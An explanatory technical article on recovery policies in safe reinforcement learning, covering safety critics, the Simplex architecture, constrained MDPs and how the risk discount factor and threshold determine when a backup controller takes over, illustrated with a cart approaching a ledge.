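# Recovery policies in safe reinforcement learning: minimising cumulative risk cost

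## Background: two goals, two policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something, such as a robot arm or a gas turbine, by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. Safe reinforcement learning also requires certain events, such as a collision or a dropped object, to be rare, and in many applications they should be rare during training as well as afterwards. One family of methods assigns these two goals to separate controllers. A task policy learns to maximise the reward, while a recovery policy learns only to keep the expected future cost of safety violations low. The recovery policy takes control whenever the task policy's next action is too risky. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) develops a version in which both controllers, and the risk estimate used to choose between them,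 are learned from data.

### A cart and a ledge

The usual mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action.

A cart rolls along a track towards a ledge at one cell per step. On each step the controller either drives or brakes. Braking takes three steps; the cart rolls one more cell on each and stops after the third. If the controller releases the brake early, the cart returns to full speed and the count starts again. The state consists of d, the number of cells of track left in front of the cart, and the number of braking steps already done. Each step of driving earns a reward of one point. A cart that never brakes goes over the ledge on step d + 1.

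A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The discounted return of a run is the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Value functions give the expected return: V(s) for a policy that starts in state s, and Q(s,a) for one that first takes action a in s and follows its own rule from then on. Actor-critic methods train two neural networks side by side. The actor is the policy, the critic is an estimate of Q, and training shifts the actor towards actions with a high estimate. On-policy algorithms learn only from steps that the current policy produced, while off-policy algorithms can also use steps from older policies, from people or from a different controller. The difference matters once two controllers take turns at the same machine, because neither of them then produces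 all of the data.

### Exploration and penalties

An algorithm cannot learn the effect of an action without data on it, so it has to explore, usually by adding randomness to its choices. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that conventional exploration rules are therefore unsafe, because any randomness leaves some chance of a damaging step. On the cart, that chance is large. A controller that tosses a coin from d = 3 onwards has to get "brake" three times in a row, which happens one time in eight. Even a policy that has learned to brake there, but replaces one action in ten with a coin toss, releases the brake too early on about one approach in seven.

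In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trace failures on real robots to the same randomness. An exploring arm breaks fragile objects or knocks them out of reach, and a person then has to fix the problem, which takes up training time. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If the carton tips over, the robot gathers no more experience until somebody has cleaned up.

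The obvious remedy is to subtract points for accidents, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. On the cart, driving over the ledge earns four more points than braking at the last safe moment (one each at d = 3, 2, 1 and 0). Without discounting, stopping is therefore the better plan only if the penalty is above four. The designer can calculate this threshold for the cart, but on a real machine nobody knows the figures in advance. Uncertain outcomes make the choice harder still. Suppose that on wet rails each step of delay before braking earns one point and adds a probability p of sliding over. With a penalty of λ, the best policy accepts the delay whenever λp is less than 1. A designer who wants to refuse any risk above one in a thousand therefore needs λ = 1,000. If a colleague later rescales the reward to ten points per step, the best policy under the same λ accepts risks of up to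 one in a hundred.

So the penalty sets how much reward the policy will give up for safety, and the designer has to guess it. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) illustrate the problem with a chemical plant whose reward is its yield. A large negative reward for an explosion will generally steer the policy away from one, but the operator still does not know how probable an explosion is. They also consider it inappropriate to measure the loss of human lives in units of yield.

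Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, extend the complaint to deep learning in general. Because a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off rather than a level of safety, practitioners look for an acceptable coefficient by trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. In one of their examples, the search took seven runs to find a coefficient that set at least half of a network's parameters to zero. Sometimes no coefficient works. Their smallest example is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit L that lies between 0 and 1. The penalised version minimises cos x + c·sin x. For every c below 1 the solution is x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and for every c above 1 it is x = 0, which respects the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. No c gives the correct solution, x = arcsin L. The example proves that penalties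 can fail this way, but because it is a plain optimisation problem, it does not show how common the failure is in control. Ramirez and colleagues also do not object to penalties where the requirement is a preference rather than a limit.

### The violation cost and the constrained problem

The alternative is to keep the two quantities apart. Let the violation cost c be 1 when the system breaks a safety constraint and 0 otherwise. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a cost of this kind and a limit on its expected sum:

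maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]
subject to E[c₀ + γ_risk·c₁ + γ_risk²·c₂ + …] ≤ ε_risk.

The cost has its own discount factor, γ_risk, which can differ from the reward's discount factor, γ. A CMDP can have several costs of any size, but Thananjeyan and colleagues use only a single cost of 0 or 1 because such labels are easier to supply than a graded measure of danger. For example, anyone can see whether a carton has fallen over.

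If γ_risk = 1 and a run ends at its first violation, its costs add up to either 1 or 0, so their expected sum is the probability of a violation. Geibel and Wysotzki prove this for what they call error states. Risk then becomes a second value function, which standard reinforcement learning methods can estimate and minimise. A designer who sets γ_risk = 1 and the limit ε_risk = 0.01 allows at most a 1% chance of failure per run, whatever the units of the reward. With γ_risk below 1, the expected sum is smaller than the probability of a violation, because a violation k steps away counts only γ_risk to the power k.

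### Two objectives and a switch

A CMDP defines a problem but not a method for solving it. Lagrangian methods can train a single policy on both return and cost, adjusting the penalty weight during training. Thananjeyan and colleagues object that these aims conflict within a single policy, since learning a task calls for wide exploration and safety calls for less of it. They use two policies instead. The task policy maximises the return and ignores the cost, while the recovery policy minimises the expected discounted violation cost and ignores the reward.

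The switch between them depends on a safety critic, a learned function Q_risk(s,a) that estimates the discounted future violation cost of taking action a in state s. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. If the action's estimated risk is at most ε_risk, the system executes it; otherwise, the system executes an action from the recovery policy. The agent therefore follows a composite of the two policies, and the state-action pairs above the threshold form the recovery set. Thananjeyan and colleagues use ε_risk for both this threshold and the limit in the CMDP, although the threshold applies to each action and the limit applies to a whole run as judged from its start.

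In the cart example, the violation occurs when the cart steps over the ledge. At d = 2 and full speed, the cart is still on the track and c is still 0, as it was at d = 200, but stopping takes three cells and only two remain. This state is irrecoverable, meaning that no violation has happened yet but no policy can avoid one. At d = 3, braking stops the cart on the last cell, while driving takes it to d = 2. With four or more cells left, the controller can safely drive for one more step, provided that it brakes in time afterwards.

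With an accurate critic, the handover therefore happens at d = 3. The task policy has learned that driving earns points, so it selects driving. With γ_risk = 1, the risk of that action is 1, so the recovery policy takes over and brakes. Recovery means steering the system from a state near a violation back to one where a violation is unlikely.

Hans and colleagues built the same trap into a simulated gas turbine. More fuel yields more power, but above half of the maximum fuel level a damaging vibration, which they call humming, grows with each step, and the controller can change the fuel by only five percentage points per step. Cutting the fuel from 90 to 50 per cent takes at least eight steps, and by their equations the humming grows nearly tenfold in that time. As a result, many states with a good current reward are ones from which failure can no longer be avoided. They call these states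 "supercritical", and they call a state like d = 3, in which the controller can still avoid a wrong action, "critical".

How early the handover must happen also depends on the recovery policy. If that policy starts braking one step late, it cannot recover from d = 3 either, so the handover has to be at d = 4. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) defines unrecoverable actions relative to a particular backup controller. An action is unrecoverable if it leads within one step to a state from which that controller can no longer guarantee safety, even if a better controller might.

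Li and colleagues call the term "recovery" misleading, because most methods that carry it prevent failures, whereas true recovery begins after one, as when a damaged robot adapts to its damage. The recovery policy on the cart, for example, brakes before anything has gone wrong. The mathematics of Recovery RL excludes repair, because an episode ends at the first violation and nothing after it counts towards the cost.

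### From Simplex to Recovery RL

The arrangement is older than its use in machine learning. In the 1990s, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University wanted factories to be able to replace control software while the plant was running, even if the new software had bugs. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes their solution, the Simplex architecture, in which a trusted safety controller backs up the new, untrusted one. They divided a plant's states into operational states, "mishap" states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between, and measured the safety margin as the distance from normal operation to the nearest mishap. They demonstrated the architecture by having a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum and inviting the audience to put arbitrary bugs into the control software.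 They reported that the bugs could not degrade the control.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains that the switching rule rejects only commands that might lead to instability. The system does not have to establish that a command is correct, only that the simple controller could cope with the result. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main flight controller should stay within the range that a second controller can stabilise. The second controller is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had by then been in use for over 25 years.

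Simplex remains in use, now with neural networks as the untrusted part. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied it to a pendulum and a small rover. For the pendulum, they could calculate the region from which the safe controller can restore balance. For the rover, they relied on a "safety envelope" of limits on speed and distance from obstacles. Engineers use such envelopes when a system's equations do not readily cover every unsafe situation. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the same decision module also returns control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable.

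In reinforcement learning, Hans and colleagues (2008) already used both a "safety function" that rates actions and a "backup policy" that leads the plant out of critical states. Their learned backup policy maximised the lowest future reward, whereas a recovery policy minimises an expected cost. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) name that work as a forerunner, along with "reset policies" that return a robot to its starting position. They first trained the safety critic in a setting that tolerates failures, such as a simulator, then used it on the real task to filter out risky actions and let the task policy choose among the rest. This method needs no second policy, but it can work only while the task policy still gives some probability to a safe action. If training on the reward has all but eliminated braking at d = 3, the filter has no safe action left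 to select.

Thananjeyan and colleagues adopted the safety critic and reintroduced a second policy as a backup, an idea they credit to robust control. Earlier control methods assumed approximate knowledge of how the system moves or an exact statement of the constraints. Recovery RL learns about both, starting from recorded violations, so it can work from camera images, for which nobody can write down the equations. It gives up the certainty that Simplex gets from a verified controller. Thananjeyan and colleagues say the mechanism keeps the system out of danger if the critic is correct and the recovery policy's actions lower the risk, but both the critic and the policy now have to be learned.

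## The safety critic: estimating the cost of future violations

Recovery RL chooses which policy controls the robot by comparing Q_risk(s,a) with a threshold. This value depends on future steps, so the system cannot measure it when choosing a policy. It has to learn to estimate the value from records of earlier steps, few of which contain a violation.

### The risk Bellman equation

Let c be the violation cost in the current state s, and let s′ and a′ be the next state and action. By definition, Q_risk(s,a) is the expected value of

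c₀ + γ_risk·c₁ + γ_risk²·c₂ + …

for a system that starts in s with action a. Every term after c₀ contains the factor γ_risk. Taking that factor out leaves c₁ + γ_risk·c₂ + …, which is the same sum started one step later, and its expected value is that of Q_risk(s′,a′). Hence

Q_risk(s,a) = c + γ_risk·E[Q_risk(s′,a′)].

This is an ordinary Bellman equation, the relation on which most of reinforcement learning rests: the value of one step equals what happens now plus the discounted value of the next step. Recovery RL needs one change to it. An episode ends at its first violation, so if c = 1 there is no next step and the second term has to vanish. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore multiply that term by (1 − c):

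Q_risk(s,a) = c + (1 − c)·γ_risk·E[Q_risk(s′,a′)].

Ending each episode at the first violation keeps the value between 0 and 1. A run then contains at most one violation, so its discounted cost is either 0 or a power of γ_risk, and the average over runs also lies between 0 and 1. If episodes continued after a violation, a robot that stayed pressed against a wall would add to the cost at every step, and with γ_risk = 0.9 the total would approach 10. A threshold of 0.3 would then be hard to relate to a probability.

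For the cart from the previous section, c is 1 once the cart is over the ledge. Suppose γ_risk is 0.9, the policy always drives, and the table of estimates starts at zero. The only data are from one recorded fall, in which the cart drove from d = 3 over the edge. The first pass through this record sets the value of being over the ledge to 1. The second sets the value of driving at d = 0 to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The next three passes give 0.81 for driving at d = 1, 0.729 at d = 2 and 0.656 at d = 3. The risk estimate spreads back one step per pass, even though c was 0 at all of these positions.

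Srinivasan and colleagues explain that a simple classifier could learn whether a single step is a failure, but not the probability of failing at some later time, because that depends on all the steps in between.

### Training the network

A table with one entry per state is impossible for a robot that sees through a camera, so the critic is a neural network. Training minimises the squared error

½·(Q_risk(s,a) − target)², where target = c + (1 − c)·γ_risk·E[Q_risk(s′,a′)].

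Suppose the memory contains a step in which the cart drove from d = 3 to d = 2. The network currently gives 0.20 for driving at d = 3, and 0.70 at d = 2 for either action. Since c = 0, the target is 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63. The estimate is 0.43 below the target, and the loss is ½ × 0.43², or about 0.092. A table with a learning rate of one half would move the estimate halfway to the target, to 0.415. A network instead adjusts its weights slightly to lower the average loss over a batch of recorded steps. Thananjeyan and colleagues use a batch of 1,000 after every step the robot takes. Because all states share the same weights, each adjustment also changes the estimates for similar states. The critic can therefore give estimates for states the robot has never visited, though they are not guaranteed to be correct.

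Two further details of the design deal with errors during training. First, the target contains the network's own estimate, so every correction to the network would also move the target. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore compute the target with a slower copy, called a target network, whose weights move 0.5 per cent of the way towards the main network's at each update (0.02 per cent in the manipulation tasks). Second, the network ends in a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The exact solution lies in that range, but without the sigmoid a partly trained network's output might not.

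Finally, they train two copies of the critic and use the higher risk estimate. For the task reward, they use the lower of two estimates, so both choices are pessimistic. They are pessimistic about risk because an underestimate lets a dangerous action through, whereas an overestimate only causes an unnecessary intervention. This precaution works when the two estimates differ, but both copies learn from the same data, so both can underestimate the risk in situations the data do not cover.

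### Whose future the number describes

The target depends on the next action, a′, which some policy has to choose. The critic estimates the risk of following that policy, and Srinivasan and colleagues treat the choice of policy as a separate design question.

The answer can change the result completely. For example, with γ_risk = 1, the risk of driving at d = 4 is the probability of going over the ledge. Suppose the task policy always drives and the recovery policy always brakes. On one approach in five, a blurred camera image hides the ledge at d = 3, and the switch lets the task policy drive on.

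| Policy in control after the step | What happens next | Q_risk |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy | The cart drives over the ledge | 1 |
| Composite policy | The cart brakes in time on four approaches out of five | 0.2 |
| Recovery policy | The cart brakes at d = 3 and stops on the last cell | 0 |
| Best possible policy | The cart brakes at d = 3 and stops on the last cell | 0 |

Driving at d = 4 therefore always ends in a fall if the task policy keeps control, but carries no risk if the recovery policy takes over. The recovery policy matches the best possible policy here only because it brakes immediately; a recovery policy that braked one step late would have a risk of 1.

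In irrecoverable states the choice of policy matters much less. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) proves that if the violation comes within H steps of such a state, the risk there is at least γ_risk^H, whatever the policy. At d = 2 and full speed, the cart goes over in three steps whether it brakes or not, so with γ_risk = 0.9 every policy has a risk of 0.729. The paper gives no such bound for safe states, since a policy can still choose an unsafe action there.

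A critic that estimates risk under the task policy alone would be a poor filter. With γ_risk = 1, it would reject driving even a hundred cells from the ledge, because a policy that always drives eventually goes over. Srinivasan and colleagues found a related problem in the choice of data. Their loss takes the next action from the recorded data, and data from the whole training period includes the random policies used at the start. A cautious action can then look dangerous because of what those policies did afterwards. In the cart example, a policy that chooses between driving and braking by coin toss may brake at d = 3, but it must also brake on the next two steps to avoid going over, and it fails to do so three times out of four. A critic trained on those runs gives braking a risk of 0.75, even though it is the only correct action. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on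 runs in which it has already filtered out the policy's risky actions.

Recovery RL applies the same principle to the composite policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues train the critic on samples from the composite policy because the task policy never acts in the environment without the filter. When explaining how its own method differs, *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) says that Recovery RL's critic evaluates the composite policy, but its list of baselines says that the critic evaluates the task policy. The Recovery RL paper supports the first description.

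They object that a critic of the composite can be overcautious. Any action that is safe under some policy is also safe under the best possible policy, so the best policy defines the largest set of actions the system could allow. Recovery RL may allow a smaller set, and would then override some actions for no benefit. RECREG instead judges each action by what would happen if the recovery policy took over immediately afterwards. As training improves the recovery policy, the set of allowed actions grows towards the largest one.

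With a threshold of 0.1, a critic of the composite policy rejects driving the cart at d = 4, while a critic of the recovery policy allows it. The rejection is justified if the composite critic's estimate of 0.2 comes from the camera actually blurring on one approach in five. If the estimate instead reflects an earlier, worse version of the switch, the critic will needlessly reject the action until further training corrects the estimate.

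A critic of the recovery policy also omits the risk from the task policy's later actions. It estimates risk as if the recovery policy kept control after the current action, but in practice the task policy proposes the next action too. If the task policy takes a new 1% risk on each of 100 steps, the chance of at least one violation is 63%, even though no single action exceeds a threshold of 0.01. An accurate critic of the composite, with γ_risk = 1, would include all of that risk in its estimate for the first step. Goodall and Belardinelli instead divide the permitted risk among the steps of a run. Dividing 1% evenly over 100 steps allows only 0.01% per step, and they call even division typically too conservative. Their method therefore avoids one source of excessive caution but has to manage another. Their experiments cannot isolate the effect of which policy the critic evaluates, because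 RECREG also changes what the task policy learns from a rejected action.

### Learning from rare violations

A critic can learn about danger only from violations and the steps that lead to them, and these are scarce. In Object Extraction, one of the simulated tasks in Recovery RL, a gripper has to lift a red block from among others without tilting any of them by 15 degrees or more. Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded 20,000 transitions (single steps) before training began, and 363 of them (1.8%) contained a violating state. A network that always output zero would match the violation label on the other 98%.

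The researchers had to provoke violations deliberately to get even that many. In the block task, they steered the gripper towards the red block and added random noise to the controls once it was close, so that blocks would topple more often. In the navigation tasks, they placed the robot at various points and drove it into the nearest obstacle. This gave higher proportions of violations, from 5.7% in the first navigation task to 17% in a maze that the robot sees only as images. The recordings don't have to show how to do the task, so a simple hand-written controller can produce them.

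Recovery RL uses these offline data to train the critic and the recovery policy before the task policy takes its first step. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed this pretraining on Object Extraction, the results became much worse. The results worsened far less when they kept the pretraining but stopped updating the critic and the recovery policy afterwards. The offline data therefore already contained most of the safety information the system needed for this task.

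They also reduced the amount of data, and performance remained good with 1,000 transitions instead of 20,000, falling significantly only below that. If the proportion of violations stayed the same, 1,000 transitions would contain only about 18 violating states. But this is one simulated task with one main kind of accident, and a robot that can fail in many ways would presumably need examples of each. The test also removed pretraining from the critic and the recovery policy together, so it does not show which of them needed it more.

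Honari and colleagues switched off pretraining for every method they compared, to make the comparison fair. Their results for Recovery RL therefore come from a version without pretraining, which mattered so much in Object Extraction. Their own method copies each unsafe transition into a second memory and trains the critic on both memories, which gives the rare violations more weight.

Another way to reduce the number of violations needed for training is to reuse data from other robots' violations. But a critic trained on one robot may be wrong for another, or for the same robot with a worn joint or a weak battery, because different behaviour now leads to the same violating states. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly. The method starts with one set of weights and several datasets, each from a robot that moves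 differently. From those weights, it takes one training step on each dataset separately and measures the resulting critic's loss. It then adjusts the starting weights to make the losses after that step as low as possible. The final critic may not be right for any robot at first, but it needs only a little new data to become so.

In one test, a simulated running robot had lost power in one of its joints. The critic had four training datasets of about 400,000 transitions each, from robots with other failures, and 40,000 transitions from the new robot. Performance was nearly the same with a quarter of the new robot's data, but clearly worse with an eighth. Across their tasks, Luo and colleagues report that the method up to halved violations compared with earlier methods. The advantage was small in two navigation tasks, where a critic trained on the pooled data of all environments did almost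 as well. Luo and colleagues suspect that the safe routes in those tasks hardly depend on how the robot moves.

Luo and colleagues also note that the transferred critic starts out pessimistic, which they consider desirable because it prevents violations early on. They attribute the pessimism to datasets that consist largely of violations, but for the running robot they count only about 14,000 violations in 400,000 transitions, or 3.5%. A more likely cause is the one Srinivasan and colleagues identified, which is that careless policies produced the data. Luo and colleagues themselves say that the critic is at first fitted to those policies.

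### Errors and uncertainty

Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in Object Extraction, the recovery policy was already in control when at least 95% of violations occurred, so the critic had flagged the danger but the recovery policy failed to avert it. They add that this count attributes a violation to the recovery policy even if the critic flagged the danger too late. But on a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, the recovery policy was not in control at any of the violations, so the critic had flagged none of them.

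One response is to bias the critic towards overestimating risk. Using the higher of two estimates is a mild form of this. Luo and colleagues mention the conservative safety critics of Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2020) as another method that could use a transferred critic. But any such bias also raises the risk estimates for safe actions, and too many false alarms keep the task policy from exploring.

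Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, keep the risk estimate and its reliability apart. Their critic outputs four numbers for each state and action. One, m, is the estimated risk on a scale that runs from minus to plus infinity, and a sigmoid converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The other three, ν, α and β, describe how strongly the training data support m. Together they give a variance,

uncertainty = β / (ν·(α − 1)).

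This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data rather than from chance. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold. In one task, the thresholds are 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. If an action has an estimated risk of 0.3, with α = 3, β = 2 and ν = 1, the uncertainty is 1.0 and the system rejects the action. If ν is 10 instead, the same estimate has more evidence behind it, so the uncertainty is 0.1 and the system executes the action.

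A network could output strong evidence for every estimate, however inaccurate. The training loss therefore includes a penalty equal to the size of the error times (2ν + α), so the penalty for a given error is larger when the network outputs stronger evidence. To check the result, Shithil and Liu trained the critic on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 runs that covered one type of failure. Its uncertainty on 50 other runs fell as the training data grew.

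Researchers usually measure this kind of uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement shows where data are lacking. In simulation, an ensemble took 7 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1 millisecond for SEVI's critic.

Shithil and Liu tested the critic on three tasks. In Block Plucking, a simulated robot removes the middle block from a stack of three. In Transport Nut, it carries a square nut to a peg. In USB Insertion, a real robot arm plugs in a connector without touching certain parts of a circuit board or pressing too hard. The baseline critic outputs only a risk estimate and is trained as Srinivasan and colleagues trained theirs. All versions use the same recovery policy, trained in advance on human demonstrations, so differences in the results should come from the critic and the switching rule. The table gives the average number of unsafe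 events during training, over five runs in simulation and three three-hour sessions on the real arm.

| Critic and switching rule | Block Plucking | Transport Nut | USB Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critic, risk only | 220 | 358 | 35 |
| SEVI critic, risk only | 234 | 360 | 32 |
| SEVI critic, risk and uncertainty | 154 | 310 | 15 |

The new critic makes almost no difference when the switch uses only its risk estimate. It helps when the system also hands over control because of uncertainty. Over the three tasks together, the combined rule led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than risk alone and 31.1% fewer than uncertainty alone. The extra interventions did not hold back learning. On USB Insertion, the final success rate was 83%, compared with 68% for the ordinary critic. The benefit remained when Shithil and Liu tried two styles of recovery on that task.

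The critics were also tested on how well they predict failures in unfamiliar conditions, such as a changed cable layout. The score is the average of the proportion of unsafe runs a critic detects and the proportion of safe runs it lets pass, so guessing gives 0.5. On USB Insertion, the ordinary critic scored 0.70 in familiar conditions and 0.58 in unfamiliar ones, while SEVI scored 0.84 and 0.74. An uncertainty estimate thus reduces the problem of missing data, but SEVI still detected only 57% of the unsafe runs in unfamiliar conditions.

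In these prediction results, the full version of SEVI let 94% of safe runs pass on familiar Block Plucking scenes, while the version that used only risk let 86% pass. Adding a second reason to intervene cannot by itself reduce false alarms, because it can only add alarms. The two versions probably also differed in something else, perhaps their thresholds, and some of the improvement may come from that.

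## How the discount factor sets the risk horizon

A safety critic multiplies the weight of a future violation by γ_risk for every step of delay, so even a perfectly accurate critic gives a distant violation a low value. If γ_risk is too low, the switch to the recovery policy may come too late to avoid a hazard. Raising it makes the critic learn more slowly and can lead it to rate almost every state as dangerous.

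### From a discount to a distance

Suppose the policy that the critic evaluates is certain to cause a violation k steps from now, and none before. Q_risk is then γ_risk^k, and the recovery policy takes over if

γ_risk^k > ε_risk.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln γ_risk, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

k < ln ε_risk / ln γ_risk.

The right-hand side is the risk horizon for a violation that is certain to occur. With γ_risk = 0.8 and ε_risk = 0.3, the horizon is 5.4 steps. A violation five steps away has a value of 0.33 and triggers the switch, while one six steps away has a value of 0.26 and does not.

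Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned both numbers for each task, looking for the highest ratio of successes to violations. Their published settings imply the following horizons. The settings for the two block tasks are from the recovery policy that plans with a learned model of the robot's movements.

| Task | γ_risk | ε_risk | ln ε_risk / ln γ_risk | Furthest certain violation that triggers the switch |
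|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 5 steps |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 3 steps |
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2.7 | 2 steps |
| Object Extraction | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6.5 | 6 steps |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8.5 | 8 steps |
| Surgical robot with camera | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5.01 | 5 steps |

If the cart drives at d = 3, it is certain to fall four steps later, even if it brakes for the last three. The switch therefore has to react to a violation at k = 4. With the Navigation 1 settings, 0.8⁴ is 0.41, which is above the threshold, so the switch fires and the cart stops on the last cell. The surgical robot's settings would also stop the cart in time, since 0.55⁴ is 0.09 and the threshold is only 0.05. With the Navigation 2 settings, driving at d = 3 has a value of 0.18, just under the threshold of 0.2, so the switch fires one step later, when the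 cart can no longer stop. With the Maze settings, it fires only at d = 1. The critic's values are correct in all four cases, but the cart still goes over the ledge with the Navigation 2 and Maze settings.

A suitable horizon depends on how long the machine needs to avoid danger. In the first two navigation tasks, for example, the control input sets the robot's velocity more or less directly, so the robot can turn away from an obstacle almost at once. If a machine needs m steps to stop, γ_risk^(m+1) must exceed ε_risk. For the cart, which needs three steps, a threshold of 0.15 requires a γ_risk above 0.62.

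### If recovery would succeed

The formula assumes that the evaluated policy continues into the hazard. If the critic instead accurately evaluates a composite policy that brakes in time at d = 3, it assigns a risk of 0 to driving at d = 4, whatever γ_risk is. The handover therefore comes at the last safe moment, and raising γ_risk from 0.8 to 0.99 would not make the cart brake earlier. The formula gives the greatest distance at which a violation that is certain to happen can trigger the handover, and the actual handover is often later.

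The formula applies directly to a critic that evaluates the task policy alone, or to one that has not yet learned that recovery works. In the navigation tasks, a newly pretrained critic is probably close to the second case, because it has learned from deliberate collisions and seen few successful escapes.

If recovery works only some of the time, the violation has a probability p, its value is p·γ_risk^k, and the horizon shrinks to ln(ε_risk/p) / ln γ_risk. With the Navigation 1 settings and p = 0.5, it falls from five steps to two. If p is below 0.375, the switch does not trigger even when the violation is due on the next step, because 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3. The threshold of 0.3 therefore corresponds to a 37.5% probability of collision on the next step, not 30%. For the surgical robot, a threshold of 0.05 corresponds to 9%. The cost limit in a CMDP depends on γ_risk in the same way.

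The horizon is less sensitive to the threshold than to the discount factor. Halving ε_risk adds ln 2 / ln(1/γ_risk) steps, which is one step at γ_risk = 0.5 and about three at 0.8. This may partly explain why Recovery RL kept violations fairly low over a range of thresholds in Object Extraction when Thananjeyan and colleagues held γ_risk fixed. They limit that finding to the values of γ_risk they tried. At γ_risk = 0.99, halving ε_risk would add 69 steps.

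### Effective horizon and continuation probability

A common rule of thumb is that a discount factor γ corresponds to an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. This is the sum of the discount weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so the whole discounted future has the same total weight as that many undiscounted steps. The effective horizon is 5 steps for γ_risk = 0.8 and 2 for γ_risk = 0.5, which happen to equal the switching horizons for Navigation 1 and Maze. For the surgical robot, the effective horizon is 2.2 steps, but the switch reacts to violations five steps away because its threshold is so low. When γ_risk is close to 1, the switching horizon is roughly the effective horizon multiplied by ln(1/ε_risk). With γ_risk = 0.99 and ε_risk = 0.05, the effective horizon is 100 steps and the switching horizon is 298.

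The discount factor can also be read as the probability that an episode continues, which is how Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe γ in a related safety equation in *λ-Reachability*. If a random draw harmlessly ended the run with probability 1 − γ_risk before each new step, a violation k steps away would happen only if the run survived k draws, which has probability γ_risk^k. Q_risk is therefore exactly the probability of a violation in this imaginary version of the task, whose runs last 1/(1 − γ_risk) steps on average. With the Maze settings, the imaginary run has an even chance of ending at every step.

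Discounting treats a run as if it could end at random at any step, although real machines do not switch themselves off at random. A policy that only postpones an accident therefore lowers Q_risk, because the imagined run may end before the accident happens, but the delay has no real benefit.

### When the critic prefers the worse action

Suppose that action A leads to certain failure in ten steps, whatever the controller does afterwards. Action B causes a failure on the next step with probability 0.2, and if nothing happens then, the system is safe for good. Anyone who wanted to avoid failure would choose B. The critic's values are

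Q_risk(A) = γ_risk¹⁰
Q_risk(B) = 0.2·γ_risk.

With γ_risk = 0.9, these values are 0.35 and 0.18, so the critic correctly rates certain failure as riskier. With γ_risk = 0.8, they are 0.11 and 0.16, and the critic rates certain failure as safer. The order reverses at a γ_risk of about 0.836, where γ_risk⁹ = 0.2. Four of the six settings in the table are below that value.

With the Navigation 1 threshold of 0.3, both actions would pass the switch, so the error would make no difference there. It does more harm once the recovery policy is in control, because that policy selects the action with the lowest Q_risk, which would be A.

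The example assumes that failure is unavoidable after A. If the evaluated policy later took an action that prevented the failure, a low value for A would be correct. Goodall and Belardinelli mention two hazards that become unavoidable well before they happen: a car that has passed its minimum stopping distance, and a submarine that fails to surface before its oxygen runs out. The longer the delay before failure, the higher γ_risk has to be. If A leads to failure in 100 steps rather than ten, the critic ranks the actions correctly only when γ_risk is above 0.984, and for any value below 1, a long enough delay reverses the ranking.

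### When the horizon is too long

Raising γ_risk lets the critic detect a possible collision earlier. Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted their pretrained critics for the navigation tasks at several values of γ_risk. As γ_risk rises, the estimated risk increases more gradually towards the obstacles. At the highest value, however, the estimated risk spreads through the whole space, and safe and unsafe states become hard to tell apart.

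For a robot on course for a wall, γ_risk = 0.8 gives a risk of 0.33 at five steps from the wall and 0.01 at twenty steps. With γ_risk = 0.99, the two values are 0.95 and 0.82, close enough that a modest estimation error could reverse their order.

The pretraining data may partly explain the high risk estimates far from the wall. Those estimates are correct for a robot that heads for the nearest obstacle, but high risk should spread much less when the critic evaluates a policy that reliably turns away. Sometimes, though, no policy can rule out a violation. If noise causes one with probability 0.001 at each step, the risk is 0.9% with γ_risk = 0.9 and 9% with γ_risk = 0.99. With γ_risk = 1 and no limit on the length of a run, the risk is 100% everywhere, so the estimate is useless for choosing between actions.

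A high discount factor also makes the critic harder to train. If every update overestimates its target by 0.01, that error carries over to the next update, multiplied by γ_risk, and a new error of 0.01 is added. The total approaches 0.01/(1 − γ_risk), which is 0.05 at γ_risk = 0.8 and 1, the entire range of the risk estimate, at γ_risk = 0.99. Recovery RL uses the higher of two estimates, which introduces an upward bias of this kind.

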